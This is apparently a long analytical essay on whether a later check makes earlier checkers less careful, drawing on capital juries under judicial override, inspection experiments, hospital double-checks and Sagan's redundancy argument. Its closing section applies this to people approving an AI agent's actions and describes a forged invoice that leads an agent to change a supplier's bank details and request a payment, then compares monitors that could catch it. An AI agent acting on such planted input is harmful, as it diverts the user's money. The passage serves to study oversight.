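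Some of the criticism in 2026 came from people who had served on Alabama's supreme court. In *I reviewed death sentences under judicial override*, Harwood (2026) asked why the state still carries out such sentences, which he had ruled on as a justice. In July, Roy Moore, a former chief justice, called for the state to restore the juries' verdicts in 26 cases in *When right becomes wrong* (Moore, 2026). A bill in the legislature would have given the prisoners new sentences. Steve Marshall, the attorney general, replied in Lee's case that the courts had repeatedly upheld the sentence and that he was thinking of the victims.

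Alabama executed Lee on 17 September. Governor Kay Ivey said his case showed why the repeal she had signed did not apply to existing sentences, since the victims' families had waited long enough (Alabama Public Radio, *Fate of reported two dozen Alabama death row inmates appears in doubt*, 2026). About two dozen other prisoners remained under override sentences, and supporters were urging her to commute them before she left office. On 20 October she commuted Toforest Johnson's death sentence, but she cited a lack of direct evidence (CBS News, *Alabama governor commutes death sentence of Toforest Johnson*), which has no bearing on the override cases. The next day, Britt (2026) called the override cases unfinished business in *Ivey served justice. She can help finish the work*.

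The Alabama campaign asks the state to treat an advisory vote as the jury's real judgment, while the Florida prisoners say that nobody should. If jurors vote less seriously when they know a judge can overrule them, a vote for life is also weaker evidence of what they would have chosen if the decision had been theirs alone. The two positions are still legally compatible, because the Supreme Court requires special reliability for a death sentence but not for a decision to spare someone's life.

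### A rule about risk

Marshall was candid in his opinion about how little the Court knew. He wrote that jurors "might" want to send a message, that it was "plausible" they would defer to senior judges, and that one could "easily imagine" the majority using the prospect of an appeal to pressure the rest into agreeing. He cited earlier rulings and professional standards, but no study of jurors. That was enough for his purpose, because he had to decide whether the state could take that risk in a death penalty case.

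Justice Anthony Kennedy made the same point in *Sawyer*. Defendants could already overturn a sentence if a prosecutor's remarks had made the hearing fundamentally unfair. He reasoned that the only defendants who needed *Caldwell* were those who had to concede that the remarks in their case had not done that much harm. The rule therefore gives defendants additional protection, and a court can enforce it without finding that any juror paid less attention or would have voted differently.

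## Whether jurors who can be overruled take less care

About five years after *Caldwell*, the Capital Jury Project began to collect the evidence about jurors that Marshall had lacked. Its interviewers spoke with people who had served on capital juries, usually in their homes and for three hours or more. The project eventually covered 1,198 jurors in 14 states, according to one of its investigators (Foglia, 2023). Valerie Hans, who studies juries, wrote that there had been no comparable national study since the Chicago Jury Project of the 1950s.

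In *The Capital Jury Project* (1995), William Bowers reported early results for 684 jurors from seven states. The investigators aimed to cover 20 or 30 trials in each state, most held since the start of 1988. Half had ended in a jury vote for death. They picked four jurors at random from each trial, offered each $20, and replaced anyone they could not find or persuade to take part.

### Whose decision the jurors thought it was

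One interview question addressed the worry in *Caldwell* almost directly. The interviewers asked jurors who they had thought was responsible for whether the defendant lived or died when they were considering the punishment. Bowers reports the answers of 655 jurors and groups nearly all of them by the sentence their jury chose.

| Answer | All jurors | Death cases | Life cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly the jury's | 27.2% | 23.6% | 31.2% |
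| Mostly the jury's, but the judge or appeal courts take over when they change its decision | 29.9% | 32.4% | 26.8% |
| Partly the jury's and partly that of the judge and appeal courts, who review every sentence | 24.3% | 26.4% | 22.1% |
| Mostly that of the judge and appeal courts, who make the final decision | 18.6% | 17.6% | 19.9% |

Bowers stresses that only about one juror in four held the jury solely responsible, but 57% placed all or most of the responsibility on the jury. The second answer, that the jury is mostly responsible, is a fair description of the law, since a court that overturns a sentence does take over the decision.

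Even the fourth answer was partly correct for some jurors. Two of the seven states, Alabama and Florida, let judges override the jury's sentencing decision, so a juror there who said the judge made the final decision had understood the instructions. The question doesn't separate those jurors from the ones Marshall had in mind, who thought an appeal court would decide whether the defendant deserved to die.

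Bowers also notes that jurors in death cases were less likely to call the decision strictly the jury's, which he links to the danger the Supreme Court described. The gap nearly disappears if the first two answers are combined (56% in death cases and 58% in life cases), and slightly more jurors in life cases gave the fourth answer. The sentence the jury imposed may also have influenced the answers. A juror who has helped send a man to death row has a reason to remember sharing the decision, and she may have read about his appeal before the interview.

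The interviewers also asked jurors to rank five candidates from most to least responsible for the punishment, and 605 did so. Bowers separates the two states where judges could override the jury from the other five, where the jury's choice bound the judge. The table shows the share of jurors who ranked each candidate most responsible.

| Most responsible | All jurors | Judge-override states | Jury-binding states |
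|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant, whose conduct determined the punishment | 46.1% | 42.6% | 47.3% |
| The law | 34.4% | 36.8% | 33.6% |
| The jury | 8.8% | 7.1% | 9.3% |
| The individual juror | 6.4% | 3.2% | 7.6% |
| The judge | 4.5% | 10.3% | 2.4% |

Four jurors in five blamed the defendant or the law, and Bowers concludes that jurors placed responsibility elsewhere. But the ranking forced them to choose between very different kinds of cause. A juror can think that a murderer brought the sentence on himself and still worry about her own vote. Jurors also seem to have understood the question in different ways, since 29% ranked the defendant last.

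The comparison between states is more useful here because judges could overrule the jury in some states but not others. Jurors in the override states were about four times as likely to put the judge first. They were less likely to put either the jury or the individual juror first (10.3%, against 16.9% in the binding states). That second difference only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, on a simple test that wrongly treats jurors from the same trial as independent. Override seems to move some felt responsibility from the jury to the judge. But nine in ten jurors in the override states did not put the judge first, and the two override states can differ from the other five in many other ways. The ranking did not include appeal courts, so it doesn't measure how much responsibility jurors placed on them.

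### "Only a recommendation"

Indiana was another state where the judge could overrule the jury. In *Where's the Buck?* (1995), Joseph Hoffmann, a law professor who worked on the project there, presented jurors' own accounts of how they had coped. Nearly all said they had found the responsibility hard to accept. Most juries began the sentencing discussion by asking whether they should be making such a decision at all, and members of one jury hugged each other and cried before they started.

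Blume (2008), in *An Overview of Significant Findings from the Capital Jury Project*, tells defence lawyers that many jurors do not take responsibility for the sentence. The Indiana interviews suggest that many jurors felt responsible at first, then looked for a way to feel less responsible. The judge often gave them one by saying that their verdict was only a recommendation. One juror remembered the judge adding that they shouldn't let it weigh on their consciences too much.

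In most of Hoffmann's juries, all but one to four members agreed on a sentence fairly quickly. He calls the remaining members "responsibility holdouts". They often wanted more time to think, and other jurors insulted some of them. He found that three arguments from other jurors worked well on the holdouts: that the verdict was only a recommendation, that the law required a particular sentence, and that they had promised during jury selection that they could vote for death.

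Some jurors have used the prospect of review to overcome reluctance to vote for death, as Marshall had imagined they might use the prospect of an appeal. On one Indiana jury, only one juror, a woman, objected to any death sentence. Another juror recalled that she gave in partly because the judge could overturn whatever they said, which "seemed to clear her conscience". On another jury, someone reassured two doubters that a vote for death did not mean the man would die, because the judge still had to accept it.

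The reassurance was often misleading. Some of the Indiana jurors knew that judges usually followed the jury. In Alabama, judges who overruled juries mostly did so to impose death. Hans, Blume and colleagues (2015), in *The Death Penalty*, cite Justice Sotomayor's 2013 count of 95 cases in which an Alabama judge had changed a jury's recommendation from life to death, and nine in which a judge had changed it from death to life. An Alabama juror who reluctantly voted for death, trusting the judge to be merciful, was probably wrong about the odds.

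None of this shows that a juror who felt less responsible took less care. One of Hoffmann's holdouts felt less responsible because of the judge's role, and said that the word "recommendation" had relieved some of her guilt about voting for death. Yet she and a few others had insisted on another day to think, which made some jurors very angry.

Another juror fits the pessimistic view better. She told her interviewer that she had given no thought to whether the defendant should die, because the choice was the judge's. Her jury had recommended death, and the judge had imposed it. If she was describing her state of mind during the trial, the instruction had kept her from thinking about the sentence as well as from feeling guilty about it. But she may have adjusted her memory afterwards to make the trial easier to live with.

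In a third case, the judge's power made the jury work harder. No juror wanted a death sentence, but they disagreed about whether the defendant had killed one of his victims intentionally. They feared that if they couldn't agree, they could make no recommendation and the judge might send him to the electric chair. They deliberated for eleven hours, about ten and a half of them on that killing, and compromised by agreeing that he had meant to kill one victim and that the state had not proved intent for the other. Like judges who write to avoid reversal, they aimed for a verdict that would protect the outcome they wanted. It's doubtful that the extra effort made their findings more accurate.

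Another jury relied on the judge to break a deadlock over guilt. One juror refused to convict if it meant taking part in a death sentence. The jury then found the defendant guilty and unanimously recommended life, though at least one juror strongly hoped the judge would impose death, which he did. Because the judge could change the sentence in either direction, these jurors could leave the hard choice to him by voting for life. Someone counting Indiana's life recommendations would have counted theirs as a vote for mercy.

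Hoffmann says his excerpts are typical, but he doesn't count how often each event in them happened, and he has no comparable interviews from a state where the jury's choice was final. Juries in those states pressure holdouts too. Two of the three arguments he describes, the appeal to the law and the reminder of a promise, would work just as well where no judge could overrule the jury.

### Quicker deliberation

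*The Decision Maker Matters* (2006), a later comparison by Bowers and three colleagues, provides the project's closest evidence on care. According to Hans and colleagues' summary, jurors whose decision was only advisory felt less responsible for the sentence than jurors whose decision was binding, and said they had deliberated more quickly and less thoroughly. This is what we would expect if review weakens care, and it concerns the jurors' conduct as well as their feelings.

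The comparison is difficult because the two kinds of state also had different voting rules. An advisory jury needed only a majority in Florida and ten votes for death in Alabama, while a jury with binding power usually had to be unanimous. A jury that needs all twelve votes has to keep talking until it persuades the last doubter or gives up. One of Hoffmann's juries argued for about five hours before agreeing, and at one point told the judge it was deadlocked. Under a majority rule, it could have stopped much earlier even if every juror had been just as attentive. Jurors might also call the shorter discussion less thorough, since the majority would not have needed to answer the minority's objections.

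Indiana offers a better comparison because its juries only advised the judge but, according to the jurors, had to be unanimous. If they also finished deliberating sooner than unanimous juries whose verdicts were binding, the voting rule could not be the reason, though differences between the states' cases and instructions might be.

Careless habits were common in Bowers's early figures, even though most of the jurors came from states without override. Interviewers asked jurors which sentence they had favoured after convicting the defendant but before hearing evidence about punishment. Half had already chosen, 29.5% for death and 20.7% for life, and nearly two thirds of those were "absolutely convinced". Around three quarters of jurors agreed that the judge's sentencing instructions had simply provided a framework for a decision that most of the jury had already made.

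Many jurors had also misunderstood the law, with 41% believing it required death when a killing was especially heinous and 32% believing it did when the defendant would be dangerous in future. None of the seven states required death in either case. Blume reports that Eisenberg, Garvey and Wells (1996), in *Jury Responsibility in Capital Sentencing*, found a similar misunderstanding in nearly a third of their jurors. Since 80% of Bowers's jurors also thought the killing in their own case was heinous, at least a fifth must have believed the law left them no choice. A juror who believes that has little reason to weigh the mitigating evidence, whoever will review the sentence.

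The possibility of an appeal could have contributed to all of this, but the figures can't show whether it did. As Sherman observes, jurors can be virtually certain that someone will appeal a death sentence. The project therefore had no group of capital jurors who believed nobody could correct a death verdict. Comparing override states with other states shows at most the effect of one additional reviewer.

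The interviews also depend on memory. Seventy per cent of jurors said that they remembered the sentencing deliberations very well, but only 55% said the same of the evidence about punishment. They may have paid less attention to that evidence at the time or found the arguments in the jury room more memorable. In some states the investigators could check jurors' recollections of the testimony against trial transcripts, but these don't record how responsible the jurors felt as they listened.

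### Whether less responsibility means more death sentences

The legal scholar Robert Weisberg suggested in *Deregulating Death* (1983) that jurors escape their distress by treating the sentence as something the law decides. He compared them to the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. When volunteers hesitated, the experimenter told them to continue and said the scientists would bear the responsibility, and many went on. Weisberg thought legal formality could reassure a juror in much the same way.

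Hoffmann presents his Indiana interviews as support for Weisberg's idea that formal rules weaken jurors' sense of responsibility. But he also quotes Weisberg, who saw no empirical proof that sentencing trials full of formal rules produced more executions than looser ones, although Weisberg thought formality might explain the sentence in some cases. Hoffmann agrees that the interviews don't show how a weaker sense of responsibility changes the sentence.

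Sherman argues, more boldly, that the less responsible jurors feel, the more likely they are to choose death. He relies on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with how they see themselves. On the account he uses, a decision causes this discomfort only if it has bad consequences and the person feels responsible for it. People will therefore avoid choices that could turn out badly when they are clearly responsible, but are freer to make them when they can hold others responsible. Sherman considers the defendant's death the consequence that jurors dread most.

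Sherman lists six places where jurors can put the responsibility for a death sentence: the law, the judge, the defendant, the appeal process, the community and the other jurors. He therefore predicts more death verdicts where juries only advise. He also points out that if appeals make jurors feel less responsible, the broad rights of appeal that opponents of the death penalty want will lead to more death sentences that then need appealing. He suggests that juries would choose death least often if no appeal were possible, though he recognises the legal and ethical objections.

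Abolishing appeals would spare lives only if juries became merciful enough to offset the death sentences that appeal courts would no longer overturn. Suppose that juries impose 60 death sentences in 100 cases and appeal courts overturn 20, so 40 remain. Without appeals, fewer defendants would face execution only if juries imposed fewer than 40 death sentences, a drop of more than a third. Any defendant sentenced to death by mistake would be unable to appeal.

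Sherman's argument also depends on jurors fearing a mistaken death sentence more than a mistaken life sentence. He admits that they might also regret a life sentence if the defendant killed again. That fear was probably common, because three quarters of Bowers's jurors thought the evidence had proved that the defendant would be dangerous. A juror who feels fully responsible for protecting the public might therefore vote for death. Which mistake a juror fears more depends on the juror and the case, so a stronger sense of responsibility could push some jurors toward death and others toward life.

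The project can't test Sherman's prediction by counting verdicts, because its investigators deliberately chose equal numbers of death and life cases. In Bowers's first table, jurors in death cases were less likely to call the decision strictly theirs, as Sherman expects. But the difference is small, and it may reflect how jurors thought about their verdict afterwards.

Delaware might seem to offer a better test, because it changed who decided whether to impose death. From 1977 a unanimous jury could impose a death sentence, and its decision was binding. In October 1991 a jury convicted four men of killing two armoured-car guards but could not agree on a death sentence for any of them, so all four received life. Within days the legislature passed a bill that gave the final decision to the judge and made the jury advisory. In 2002 the state began to require a unanimous jury to find at least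 one aggravating circumstance, but the judge still chose the sentence.

Hans and colleagues studied 146 cases that reached a sentencing hearing between 1977 and 2007. Under jury sentencing, 11 of 57 cases (19%) ended in death. After a 1991 law gave the decision to judges, 31 of 58 (53%) did, and after 2002, 12 of 31 (39%) did. Judges remained significantly more likely than juries to choose death when the study adjusted for aggravating and mitigating factors, the heinousness of the killing, whether the killer was a stranger, and the county. Prosecutors don't seem to have saved the worst cases for judges, since about a quarter of homicides led to a capital sentencing hearing in the first period of judge sentencing, compared with 12% under juries.

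This is good evidence that the choice of decision-maker affects the sentence, but it doesn't measure how carefully jurors worked. Judges set the sentences after 1991, and they may have been more willing than jurors to impose death. The voting rule also changed. Under the old law, one juror's vote against death was enough for a life sentence, while under the new law the judge decided alone. Death sentences could therefore have risen even if every advisory juror listened as closely as jurors had before.

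Comparing how many jurors favoured death in similar cases before and after 1991 would test Sherman's prediction more directly, but it would show only which way they leaned. Sherman concedes that there is no objective standard for the right number of death sentences, so a rise or fall can't show whether jurors are deciding better or worse. If he is right that jurors who feel more responsible favour death less often, people's views of that effect will depend on whether they oppose all executions or want an eye for an eye.

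It is easier to judge how careful a juror was than whether she chose the right sentence. She might think the law requires death when it doesn't, or misremember what a witness said. These are mistakes whichever sentence she prefers, so researchers can score them without deciding whether the defendant deserved to die.

### Telling jurors that the decision is theirs

Hoffmann wanted judges to tell every capital jury, in strong and unequivocal terms, that moral responsibility for the sentence rests with each juror. He thought the *Caldwell* rule against misleading jurors did not go far enough, because his interviews suggested that they would use almost any information, even accurate information, to play down their own part. He didn't draft an instruction himself, but he admired one that a California judge had given in *McGautha v. California*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The judge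 told jurors that the law set no standard for choosing between life and death, and that their verdict must express "the individual opinion of each juror". Later rulings have somewhat limited juries' freedom to choose.

Instructing jurors that nobody else is responsible would be awkward where a judge can overrule them, because it would be false. In Indiana, though, a fuller account of the law might have made jurors feel more responsible. The state's supreme court had said it would uphold a judge's death sentence over a jury's recommendation of life only if the facts pointed so clearly to death that the recommendation was unreasonable. A vote for life therefore carried much more weight than the word "recommendation" implied, and Hoffmann thought jurors were very unlikely to realise this.

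He acknowledged that no available research showed how best to make jurors feel responsible, and that plainer words were only his guess. Bowers's results are a reason for caution, because most jurors held the defendant or the law chiefly responsible even where the judge had to follow their verdict. If a judge says that no higher court will relieve them of the decision, jurors can still tell themselves that the law requires death, so the instruction would probably have to correct that mistake too.

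A mock-jury experiment could test the proposal. Researchers would show every jury the same recorded sentencing hearing, with one of four endings assigned at random. Some juries would hear nothing about an appeal, some a remark like the one in *Caldwell*, some an accurate account of how little an appeal court reconsiders, and some Hoffmann's instruction. All of them would follow the same voting rule, which would remove the main problem with comparing states.

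The researchers could then ask participants how responsible they felt and, as a separate measure of care, test what they remembered of the evidence and the law. They could also plant an error, such as a closing speech that misstates what a witness said, and record which juries noticed it. If the juries that heard about an appeal felt less responsible but caught the error as often as the others, the remark would have changed their feelings without making them less careful. If they also voted for death more often, that would support Marshall's fear that such remarks bias juries toward a death sentence.

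Any such experiment is limited because the participants know nobody will die. Several of the Indiana jurors cried or prayed over the decision, and one had nightmares for months. People who feel none of that distress have much less reason to look for someone else to make the choice. Even if a remark about appeals had no effect on them, it could still matter a great deal to a real jury.

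## Whether a second check makes the first one worse

Inspection experiments can measure care by the errors that people catch. A researcher who hides 36 targets in 320 images can count how many an inspector misses, whereas nobody knows how many death sentences were mistakes. However, only some inspection experiments tested people who check first.

### Expecting a colleague to check

Engineers use ultrasound to look for flaws in the copper canisters designed to hold spent nuclear fuel. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) had 29 people, mostly trainee inspectors, search ultrasonic images of a canister part and measure the flaws they found. Each person did the task twice, once after being told they were working alone and once after being told a partner would repeat the task after them. Bertović balanced the order of the two conditions and promised anonymity in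 both, so participants could rely on the partner without worrying that anyone would trace a missed flaw to them.

Expecting a partner to follow made no significant difference. Participants missed about one flaw in 37 either way, and they mismeasured five when working alone and six when expecting a partner. But these flaws were evidently easy to find, so someone paying less attention might still have found nearly all of them.

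Cymek and Manzey used a busier task in *Sequential Human Redundancy* (2022). As Cymek later described it, participants did three jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant, one of which was checking the quality of the products. Some checked alone, while others checked before or after a partner. The second checker could see the first one's ratings in one experiment but not in the other. In both experiments, people who went first put as much effort into checking as people who worked alone. The other two jobs gave them a reason to put less effort into checking, which makes this result more informative than if checking had been their only job.

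Cymek's own experiments with simulated mammograms, published in 2024, support the same conclusion. Participants looked for a letter E in grainy images that also contained harmless Fs. The table shows how many of the nine targets they found.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second inspector can't see the first one's marks | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
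| Second inspector sees marks from a scripted partner | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |

The top row averages the four quarters of the session. The bottom row covers only the last quarter, when the scripted partner stopped marking targets, because until then the second inspectors had nothing left to find.

In both experiments, first inspectors found about a quarter more targets than people working alone, though neither difference was statistically significant. When a partner would see their marks, they also averaged 3.84 false alarms, compared with 1.58 for people working alone. That difference wasn't significant either, but it suggests that some of the extra detections came from marking anything doubtful rather than from looking harder.

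The result in the top row is harder to reconcile with the view that review weakens care. Cymek had told those pairs that only their combined result would count, and nobody was going to see the first inspector's marks, so a first inspector who slacked off would not have been caught.

Cymek had only about 20 people in each group, so she could have missed a modest drop in care. But her averages leaned towards more care, and Bertović and the 2022 experiments found no drop either. All these volunteers expected a partner to repeat the whole job, which was a strong reason to ease off in the junior doctor's case. None of them faced a weak review, such as an audit of one file in twenty, where even a small drop in care would cancel the benefit of the review. They also worked for only an hour or two, with a partner they had no history with. An inspector who has handed her work to the same trusted colleague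 for ten years may behave differently.

### Following someone else's work

A drop in care is easier to find among people who check second than among those who check first. In Cymek and Manzey's 2022 study, second checkers who could see the ratings of a nearly faultless partner checked less and less as the session went on. Compared with people working alone, they missed more of the defects that their partner had let through. They didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks.

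In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had participants look for 12 errors in transcripts, either alone or as part of a chain that could include a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer. Bertović reports that people working alone made fewer errors than people in a chain. Since some people in the chains came before the other checker, this is the nearest thing to evidence that first checkers become less careful. However, the specific loss Cymek describes from the study was among people who came after another checker. They spent less time and missed more errors when that checker was highly reliable, but not when it was less reliable.

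A first inspector's good reputation may affect the second check less than visible mistakes do. Bertović gave 55 people a set of inspection reports with 13 errors, including three missed flaws and eight wrong measurements. She told some of the participants that the first inspector had long experience with ultrasound. She expected this group to check less carefully, but they didn't, and they rated the inspector no more highly than the others did. Cymek attributes this to the participants seeing for themselves that the inspector was only moderately reliable.

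In the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues, the students who followed a robot were also checking second. They searched as much of each board as students working alone, but found about one fewer of the five defects the robot had missed. Cymek and colleagues compare this with a study of pilots who looked at the autopilot's mode display but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

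There are two reasons to treat the result cautiously. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic gives about 0.07, which misses the usual threshold. The two groups also had different amounts of practice. By the time the robot began to miss defects, the students working alone had spent three quarters of the session finding every defect themselves, while those working with the robot had seen each one already marked. The students working with the robot may have been less skilled at spotting an unmarked scratch, as well as less alert.

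Cymek's 2024 experiment used nearly the same design with a supposed human partner, who marked every target for three quarters of the session and then missed nine in a row. The second inspectors found 3.05 of those nine on average, hardly fewer than the 3.21 found by people working alone. The area they searched held steady or rose slightly in the last quarter, perhaps because so many misses were hard to overlook. The robot's five misses came among 19 correct marks, which may have kept the students trusting it.

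Whatever the size of the effect, a first checker has no finished work to copy.

### Sharing a screen

The strongest evidence of loafing comes from people who work side by side. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, pairs monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, and each member found a quarter fewer failures than a person working alone. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, found a similar effect among 36 people in a simulated control room. Each member of a pair cross-checked less than a person working alone, and the pair's total did not differ significantly from one person's.

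Two people checking together can still catch more failures than one person alone, even if each catches a quarter fewer than they would alone. If their misses are unrelated, the pair should catch more whenever a person alone catches fewer than eight failures in nine. At exactly eight in nine, each member of the pair catches six in nine and together they catch eight in nine, so the partner adds nothing. If a person alone catches fewer than that and such a pair still does no better, its members must tend to miss the same failures.

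McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology laboratories. None found that two people detected errors better than one. This is striking because dangerous industries have used two-person checks for decades, but nine studies of mostly fair quality aren't enough to settle the question.

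In Cymek's later mammogram experiments, pairs did much better than single inspectors. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, pairs found 71% of the targets, against 40% for people working alone. Two people working independently who each found 40% would find about 64% between them. These results probably differ from those of the earlier studies partly because a person who misses most of the targets leaves many for a partner to find. The pairs spent 15.3 seconds on each image, against 8.0 for a single inspector, so the experiment can't show whether two people do better than one person who looks for twice as long.

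### Nurses and radiologists

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. Guidance from the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service describes an independent second check as one in which each person goes through the whole process without knowing the other's result. On a ward, the nurses may instead do what researchers call a primed check, in which the nurse who prepared the dose holds up the syringe and says what is in it, and her colleague agrees.

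Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched staff give medicines to children in hospital. Staff nearly always carried out the required double checks, but rarely did so independently. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024), an account of the research by the consultancy Human Reliability, puts compliance above 90% and the share of independent checks at 1%. Primed (non-independent) checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with single checks. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

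Westbrook and colleagues counted errors in the doses that patients received, so their results don't show how carefully the first nurse worked. If the second nurse approved doses without really checking them, the equal error rates suggest that the first took about as much care as she would have alone. If the second nurse did catch some errors, the first must have made more of them, and the two effects cancelled out. An observer would have to record the dose before the second nurse arrived to tell these cases apart.

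Human Reliability reports a small benefit when nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it. A nurse who asks for a second check probably has a particular doubt, which gives her colleague something to look for. The more careful nurses may also ask more often.

Other research on double-checking medicines is thin. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found limited evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and Li, 2019) identified 13 studies but rated only three as good, and only one of those linked double checks to fewer errors. Ten of the 13 were observational, according to Patient Safety Solutions, so differences between the drugs or the nurses could have hidden a benefit or created the appearance of one.

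Defenders of double checks reply that hospitals use them badly. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues that a few independent checks at the most dangerous points would work better than many hurried ones, and notes that only two of the studies in the review tested this selective policy. ECRI's *Independent double checks* cites a comparison in which a single check caught 9% of dosing errors and a double check caught 33%. For drugs drawn from the wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%.

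Those figures give no sign that the first checker became less careful. Two people checking independently, each as accurate as the single checkers, would be expected to catch about 17% of the dosing errors and 79% of the wrong vials. The double check caught more of both, though it still missed two thirds of the dosing errors. The comparison measured only the pair's combined result, however, and not the first checker's own performance.

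Seniority can also weaken a second check. According to Patient Safety Solutions, hospital staff said in interviews Armitage published in 2008 that people defer to a first checker who ranks above them. Armitage also reviewed incident reports and found that hospitals seldom asked why a double check had failed. If a junior colleague misses a first checker's errors and the hospital never investigates, the first checker faces little of the exposure that is supposed to keep her careful.

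In breast screening, two radiologists often read the same mammogram. In the research Cymek surveyed, some studies reported a small gain in cancers detected, some reported none, and one reported a gain that was outweighed by extra false alarms. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared second readers in the Netherlands who could see the first reader's findings with second readers who couldn't. When they couldn't, the detection rate was slightly higher, but there were also slightly more false alarms. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect on the first reader, who knew under both arrangements that another reading would follow. None of the mammography studies Cymek surveyed separated the two readers or measured their effort. An experiment that did would send some of the first reader's films to a second reader and others straight to the patient's doctor, and tell the first reader beforehand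 which were which.

### Sagan's warning about extra safeguards

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons and accidents, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at a nuclear site can make it less secure, because an extra guard could be working for the thieves. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, a team of ten has an almost 10% chance of including at least one traitor.

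His more general arguments apply to any backup. One is that backups often fail together. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, each a backup for the others. Similarly, two nurses who calculate a dose from the same wrong body weight will reach the same wrong answer, even if both work carefully and independently.

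Another problem is what Sagan calls social shirking. In Bertović's summary, people who know about the backup neglect unpleasant duties because they assume somebody else will do them. Sagan also thought that organisations take more risks when they feel safer. For example, a hospital might introduce double checks and then decide it can manage with fewer nurses.

Shirking has to be severe to make two full checks worse than one. Suppose an inspector working alone catches 80% of faults. Two inspectors who each catch only 70% will still catch 91% together if their misses are unrelated. Each one's rate would have to fall to about 55% before the pair did no better than one inspector working alone. And if the second inspector repeats the whole job as carefully as someone working alone, the pair will catch at least as many faults as one person, even if the first inspector does nothing.

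So a careless first checker can't produce Sagan's result in a full double check unless the second checker is careless too, which could happen when each relies on the other. Side-by-side monitoring came close, since the pairs did no better than one person. Pairs working in sequence did better. Cymek and Manzey's second checkers cut back sharply on checking, but the pairs still checked more products and found more defects than people working alone.

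Sagan's warning is more serious for reviews that cover only part of the work, because the reviewer can't make up for much. It is also serious when the check takes time from other work. A nurse who has to leave her patients to confirm a colleague's syringe has fewer minutes for the next dose she prepares. Her first check could then get worse even if she feels just as responsible and doesn't expect a colleague to catch her mistakes. PSQH lists lack of time as a recurring reason double checks fail.

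### Remedies that researchers have tried

The usual advice is to hide the first result from the second checker. In the chemical-plant experiments, second checkers who couldn't see their partner's ratings showed no loss of effort. In the mammogram experiments, hiding the first inspector's marks made little difference. In the last quarter of the session, pairs found 70% of the targets when the marks were hidden and 67% when the second inspector supposedly saw them. Cymek calculated the second figure by combining first inspectors' real marks with the work of people who had seen a script instead, so it isn't the score of any real pair. In hospitals, independent checks were so rare that Westbrook and colleagues could say little about whether they work.

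Hiding the first result has a possible drawback, because it can also hide the first checker's mistakes from the one person likely to notice them. First inspectors who expected a partner to see their marks spent longer on each image than people working alone, though the difference just missed statistical significance. First inspectors whose marks stayed hidden did not spend longer than people working alone.

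A rule for German nuclear plants prevents inspectors from copying each other but lets each learn what the other found. For manual ultrasonic tests of the main reactor circuit, an inspector for the owner and an inspector for the authority each do the whole test separately, then compare results until they broadly agree. Bertović notes that in practice the two often know each other and may have seen the results of earlier inspections. Experts told her that in the chemical industry, the supervisor who does the second check usually looks only at the report sheet.

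Individual feedback has the best experimental support. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, the expectation of feedback removed the loss, and the pair then did better than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel (2013) had also found, in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, that it reduced the loss. The participants were to get the feedback only after the session, so the expectation itself made them more careful. Both experiments tested people working side by side. The equivalent for someone who checks first would be the radiologist's list of missed fractures, which neither experiment tested.

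Lowering people's trust in their partner works too. Marold (2011), whose study Bertović describes, told some participants that the person sharing their monitoring task might be slacking, and they put in more effort to compensate. An employer would find it hard to tell all its staff this about their colleagues. Cymek suggests a more honest method for trainee screeners. They would check after a person who is good but not perfect, so that they find real misses early and learn that a second look is worthwhile.

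Experimenters can easily give feedback in a laboratory because they know every right answer. In ordinary work, an error that both checkers miss may never be discovered. Planting known errors makes some feedback possible there too. Airport scanners project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, partly because people tend to overlook things they rarely see, and each fake shows whether the screener was paying attention. Cymek mentions the practice as a way to raise detection, but her experiments didn't test it, so they don't show whether it would keep a first checker careful when a second check will follow.

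To test whether a second check makes the first one worse, the planted error has to reach the first checker, and the record has to show whether she caught it before anyone else looked. A hospital that plants a wrong dose in the queue and records only that it never reached a patient has tested only how the two nurses perform together. The hospital would also need a reliable way to intercept the dose if both nurses missed it.

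## Whether people approve AI actions less carefully when other safeguards follow

Testing people who approve an AI system's actions is safer than planting wrong doses in a hospital, because an experimenter can show them a dangerous request and never carry it out. Several recent experiments hid bad requests or faulty work this way, and surveys have asked software developers how closely they read what they approve. The results leave little doubt that people often approve things they shouldn't, but it is much less clear whether they do so because they expect something else to catch the mistake.

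### What stands behind an approval

Suppose the owner of a small company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a file editor. She asks it to update the supplier records and pay what is due. One of the latest invoices is a forgery that gives a new account number for a supplier. The agent reads the invoices and asks to change that supplier's account number in a file. An approval prompt shows her the file and the new number, and she approves. After making the change, the agent asks to pay the supplier €4,000, and she approves that too.

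Several safeguards might stand behind her, and they differ in what they can still put right.

| Safeguard | Wrong number in the file | Payment to the forger |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that checks each action before it happens | Can stop the change | Can stop the payment |
| Monitor that raises an alarm afterwards | Someone can correct the file | Someone can ask the bank for the money back, perhaps too late |
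| Colleague who reviews the file the next day | Can correct the file | Can prevent only the next payment |
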